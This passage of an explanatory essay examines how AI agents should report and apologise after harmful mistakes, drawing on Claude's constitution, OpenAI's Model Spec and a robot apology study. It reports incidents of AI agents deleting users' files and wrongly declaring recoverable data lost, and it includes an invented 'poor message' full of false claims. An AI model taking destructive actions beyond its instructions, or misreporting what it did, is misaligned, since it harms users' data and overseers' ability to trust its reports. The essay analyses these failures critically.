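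| Brief apology and report | "Sorry", followed by the same report |
| Full empathic apology | "I'm so sorry. Those were the only pictures of your wedding day, and you must be heartbroken. I should have taken more care." |
| Report from the agent, apology from a named person | The same report, then a phone call from Hannah |

None of the experiments described earlier compared all four, so any ranking has to combine separate findings.

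### Choosing between the four designs

Most of the value of prompt disclosure comes from its content, so a report without an apology still gives readers everything they can act on. It also makes no claim about remorse that could mislead them. Alnasser and colleagues found that "sorry" often didn't signal a correction, and leaving it out keeps readers from assuming one. A system administrator reading the message at 3 am probably doesn't want an apology. But Fischbacher and Utikal found that victims expect one and may punish its absence. Nobody knows how far this applies to software, but the couple could reasonably feel insulted if they received only the two sentences in the table and nobody from the studio contacted them.

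Adding "sorry" meets that expectation and is probably the best default for small failures. Users tend to prefer some explanation to a bare apology, and Kureha's worry about misplaced blame matters little when the people behind the machine have done nothing seriously wrong. The agent should apologize only for errors that its records confirm. It also shouldn't apologize just before making a request, such as "May I run another command?", because the evacuation experiment suggests that an apology is most persuasive just as someone is deciding.

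A full empathic apology has more merit than its critics allow. Participants preferred one after the chatbot gave biased career advice. Sympathy appealed most to those who thought chatbots had little agency, so people can like such an apology without being deceived. It may also be the only kindness available at night, when no employee is on duty.

But the need for sympathy grows with the harm, and so does the danger of misleading people. The couple would want comfort, but they would also have good reason to find out who let software delete the only copies. An empathic apology is therefore more appropriate after a tactless reply than after the loss of an album. The agent can keep some of the benefit by naming the loss without claiming a feeling. For example, it can say "These were the only copies of your wedding photographs," which is true and acknowledges what the couple have lost.

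After serious harm, Hannah should apologise herself, and the agent should only report what happened. She can accept blame for the access she gave it, pay for a new session and change its permissions, and the couple can hold her to what she says. The agent should still send its report at once, so that the couple can learn what happened before she apologises. A small studio has time for a personal apology, but the shop can't write one to each of its 50,000 overcharged customers. It could refund everyone automatically and publish one apology signed by the manager responsible for pricing. Whoever controls the agent's permissions should sign the apology, not the employee who typed the instruction.

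What the agent should do also depends on who was hurt. A user who has lost files is already reading the agent's messages, but an injured third party may never have heard of the agent, and an unexpected email from it could be one more intrusion, as it would have been for Rob Pike. In that case, the agent should normally report to the operator, who can then contact the victim.

| Harm | To the user | To a third party |
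|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible | Brief apology and report | Report to the operator, who passes on a brief apology |
| Serious, or of unknown size | Report at once, then an apology from a named person | Report to the operator at once, then an apology from a named person |

Urgent warnings are an exception. If the agent has sent the couple's address to a stranger, the couple needs to know immediately, no matter who tells them. Many small failures with the same cause should also count as one serious failure.

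### What developers ask of their models

Operators can build on the guidance that developers publish and train their models to follow. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic wants its Claude models to care about the consequences of their actions, to "take ownership of" their "behavior and mistakes", and to learn from those mistakes as an ethically mature adult would, but without "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". Part of the reason is that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse, because fear distorts their judgement.

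Askell and colleagues would also like Claude to be able to express any emotions it may have. But they ask it to follow professional norms at work, where people rarely share minor feelings, and mention the potential harm of "overclaiming feelings". They say Claude shouldn't tell even white lies or sound more confident than it is, and should volunteer information the user would want. An agent that met these standards wouldn't apologise for an imaginary error to calm someone down, or call data unrecoverable without checking.

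"Ownership" is ambiguous in the same way Smith found "responsibility" to be, since a person can own a mistake by accepting blame or just by cleaning up. Askell and colleagues also describe Anthropic as "ultimately responsible for Claude", and expect operators to take responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. So the model, the developer and the operator each have some responsibility. Claude mentioned only its own when it told William Baude that it had deleted his files through its "own carelessness".

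Operators can give Claude a different name and personality, restrict its topics and have it keep some business information private. They may not use it to deceive users harmfully or withhold information in ways that damage users' interests. Hannah could stop a Claude agent from revealing which company made its model, but she would presumably break the rules if she ordered it to hide a deletion from an employee who could still recover the files. The couple have less protection because these limits mainly concern users. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards third parties like the couple, but Hannah decides who tells them about the loss, who apologises and what the studio pays.

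OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands the request "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the user's files (OpenAI, 2025). To limit such damage, it says, agents should prefer reversible actions, and might make a backup or do a dry run before an irreversible one. It also suggests "documenting executed actions clearly and outlining reversal or mitigation procedures". An agent that did this could base its report on a record made at the time rather than on an explanation written after somebody complained.

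In another example, a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, and OpenAI's preferred reply offers to archive them instead, so that the user can get them back. Summer Yue could have recovered her emails if her agent had archived them. In a third example, a user has a problem with a peer, and the assistant may suggest what to say but must not message the peer by itself. By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't email the couple an apology that nobody asked it to send.

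The rule about controlling and communicating side effects has the highest authority in the Model Spec, so operators and users can't override it. They do help decide what the agent may do, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further revision in August 2026, which clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A complaint about something the model never did rests on a false premise, so the clarification might reduce unwarranted apologies.

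Models don't always follow their developers' guidance. OpenAI has measured overall compliance with its Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle their own mistakes. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Three months after the constitution came out, the PocketOS agent, which ran on Claude, wrote that it had "violated every principle", which is close to the self-flagellation Anthropic wanted to avoid.

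### An apology that comes with a change

Even if a developer asks a model to learn from its mistakes, an apology in one conversation doesn't by itself affect the next. In 2023, Harland and colleagues built a system that changes its behavior when it apologizes, using a method they call Act-Assess-Apologise.

They tested it on a simulated robot in a living room laid out as a grid. The robot had to collect rubbish and return home without leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which earn the most reward, but it kept a separate score for each aim. It earned 50 points for finishing the job and lost one for each step. Displacing the table or disturbing the cat took 50 points off the score for that aim. In both room layouts, the robot couldn't finish the job without doing one or the other.

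The method works as follows:

1. **Train.** Over 4,000 practice episodes, each an attempt at the job, the robot learns different ways of behaving for different priorities.
2. **Act.** With training over, it takes its next action in front of a user.
3. **Assess.** It checks whether the user has become upset. If so, it looks for a harm it caused at that moment, such as displacing the table.
4. **Apologise.** It uses a template to acknowledge the harm, explain what it did and say what it will avoid. It does this at most once per episode.
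5. **Adjust.** It gives the neglected aim a higher priority, which switches it to another behaviour it has already learned. If the aim already had priority, the robot says that it can't improve any further.

The robot then returns to the second step. It needs no retraining.

Suppose, in a simplified case with two aims, that the robot can reach the rubbish and get home in 5 steps by running over the cat's tail, or in 15 steps by going around it.

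| Route | Job score | Cat score |
|---|---|---|
| Over the tail | 50 − 5 = 45 | −50 |
| Round the cat | 50 − 15 = 35 | 0 |

A common way to balance two aims is to give one of them a weight, *w*:

total = job score + *w* × cat score.

When *w* is 0.1, the route over the cat's tail scores 40 and the route round the cat scores 35, so the robot chooses the route over the tail. If the robot apologises and raises *w* to 0.5, the score for the route over the tail falls to 20, and the robot chooses the route round the cat, which still scores 35.

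Harland and colleagues used minimum scores, called thresholds, instead of weights. In this example, the robot at first accepts any cat score down to −50, so both routes qualify and it takes the faster one. After apologising, it requires a cat score of 0, and only the longer route qualifies. The two methods can disagree when the longer route takes many more steps. If going round took 45 steps, its job score would be 5, and a robot with *w* at 0.5 would go back to running over the tail, which would score 20 overall. A robot with the threshold would still go round, unless it had also set a high minimum for the job.

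In the experiment, a simulated user cared about the table, the cat, both or neither. When the user cared about just one of them, the robot did significantly better on that aim after apologising. In the second room, with a user who cared only about the cat, it apologised 78 times over 80 runs of ten episodes each. After that roughly one apology per run, it nearly always spared the cat and displaced the table instead, which this user didn't mind.

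A user who cared about both was harder to satisfy. In the same room, the robot apologised in all 800 episodes, and its apologies scored 99% for accuracy, but it kept disturbing the cat. In the first room, the robot often protected the table by never finishing the job. Harland and colleagues think this is desirable if the harm would be serious, but a user who only wanted a tidy living room might disagree.

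The apology did not change the robot's route. The user's reaction triggered both the apology and the new threshold, so the robot could have made the same change without apologizing. The benefit of linking them is that "I will avoid the cat" describes a real change in the robot's priorities, even if the robot doesn't always manage to avoid the cat.

Today's language-model agents are far from able to do this. The robot's designers had listed every harm it could apologise for, only those harms upset the user, and the robot always knew when the user was upset. A language-model agent can cause harm that nobody foresaw, and its users sometimes blame it wrongly. If it changed its priorities after every complaint, it would learn from the false ones too. It also has no ready-made set of behaviours to switch between by changing a number. Harland and colleagues, in *Adaptive Alignment*, have since proposed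 using such adjustments to serve users with different and shifting preferences.

When an agent deletes something by mistake, operators could already have the software around it withdraw the agent's permission to delete and then generate the sentence "Deletion is now off" from the new setting. This would prevent the agent from announcing a change that hadn't been made.

### Two messages about a deleted folder

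Suppose that on a Tuesday, Tom, an editor at the studio, asks the agent to clear old exports from a shared drive. The agent also deletes "Albums in progress", a folder that four editors use. Hannah has arranged in advance to handle any recovery herself. A poor message to the editors might read:

> I am so deeply sorry. I have made a catastrophic, unforgivable mistake. While clearing disk space, I panicked and deleted your shared folder. I violated every rule I had and betrayed your trust. I can only imagine how devastated you must be, and I feel terrible. The files are gone forever. This was entirely my fault, and I promise it will never happen again. Please forgive me. If you give me permission, I can start rebuilding the folder right away.

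A better one would be:

> This is the studio's clean-up agent. At 2.05 pm today I deleted the shared folder "Albums in progress" (1,140 files). Tom had asked me to clear old exports, and this folder was not on his list. I don't know why my command included it, or whether anyone has another copy. The storage service keeps deleted files for 48 hours, so they may be recoverable until 2.05 pm on Thursday. Please don't empty the bin. I have not tried to restore anything. I have stopped the clean-up job. Hannah Cole, who owns the studio, decides what I can delete and is in charge of the recovery. I sent her the command log at 2.07 pm.

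In their 2024 review, Harland and colleagues list twelve components of an apology. Nine of these can appear in the wording of a message, and the poor message has all nine.

| Component | Poor message | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| Cue, such as "sorry" | "I am so deeply sorry" | None |
| Responsibility | "entirely my own fault" | Admits deleting a folder that wasn't on the list |
| Affirmation of the problem and its impact | "deleted your shared folder" | Folder, time and number of files |
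| Explanation | "I panicked" | Cause unknown, log sent to Hannah |
| Moral admission | "betrayed your trust" | None |
| Regret | "I feel terrible" | None |
| Reform | "it will never happen again" | Clean-up job stopped |
| Repair | Offer to rebuild the folder | How long the files may be recoverable |
| Petition for forgiveness | "Please forgive me" | None |

The other three components are listening and responding to the victim, showing concern for them, and keeping the commitments made in the apology. The agent can keep those commitments only after it sends the message.

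In studies by Lewicki and colleagues, apologies with more components worked better, but they came from a human job applicant, who could have meant them. A component of an agent's message helps the editors only if it is true, and much of the poor message is either false or impossible to check.

The better message starts with facts that Hannah can check against the log. It includes the number of files so that the editors know how much to look for, which they couldn't learn from "I broke something." The agent then admits that it doesn't know the cause, because a confident guess such as "I panicked" might lead Hannah to fix the wrong thing.

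The paragraph about recovery is the most useful. The Replit and PocketOS agents both gave up on data that turned out to be recoverable, and an editor who believes the files are "gone forever" may let the 48 hours run out. The agent leaves the restoration to Hannah because its own attempt could make things worse, as happened with the coding agent that replied "Sorry, typo".

In the poor message, the agent apologizes several times and then immediately asks for permission to do more work, when the editors may be most inclined to agree. In the better one, the agent says that it has stopped. It doesn't promise that the mistake will never happen again, because that depends on whether Hannah withdraws the agent's access to shared folders.

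The poor message also hides Hannah's decision to give the agent that access, because it calls the deletion "entirely my own fault". The better message names her and makes clear that Tom didn't ask for the deletion. It doesn't say that Hannah is sorry or that the studio is reviewing its procedures, because the agent can't know either. Grok's note announced a review at xAI, but a user, not the company, had asked for the note.

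The decision to leave out "sorry" has the least evidence behind it. Some editors may find the message cold, and adding "I'm sorry" to the first paragraph would do little harm, since they can already tell from the message who is in charge. But at 2.07 pm nobody knows whether the loss is permanent, and Hannah can give a better apology once she knows. She might write that afternoon: "I gave the agent access to that folder, and I shouldn't have. I'm sorry. We have recovered 1,122 of the 1,140 files, I have removed its access, and I'll pay you for the time it takes to redo the other 18." If any of those 18 were a couple's only copies, she should ring the couple too.
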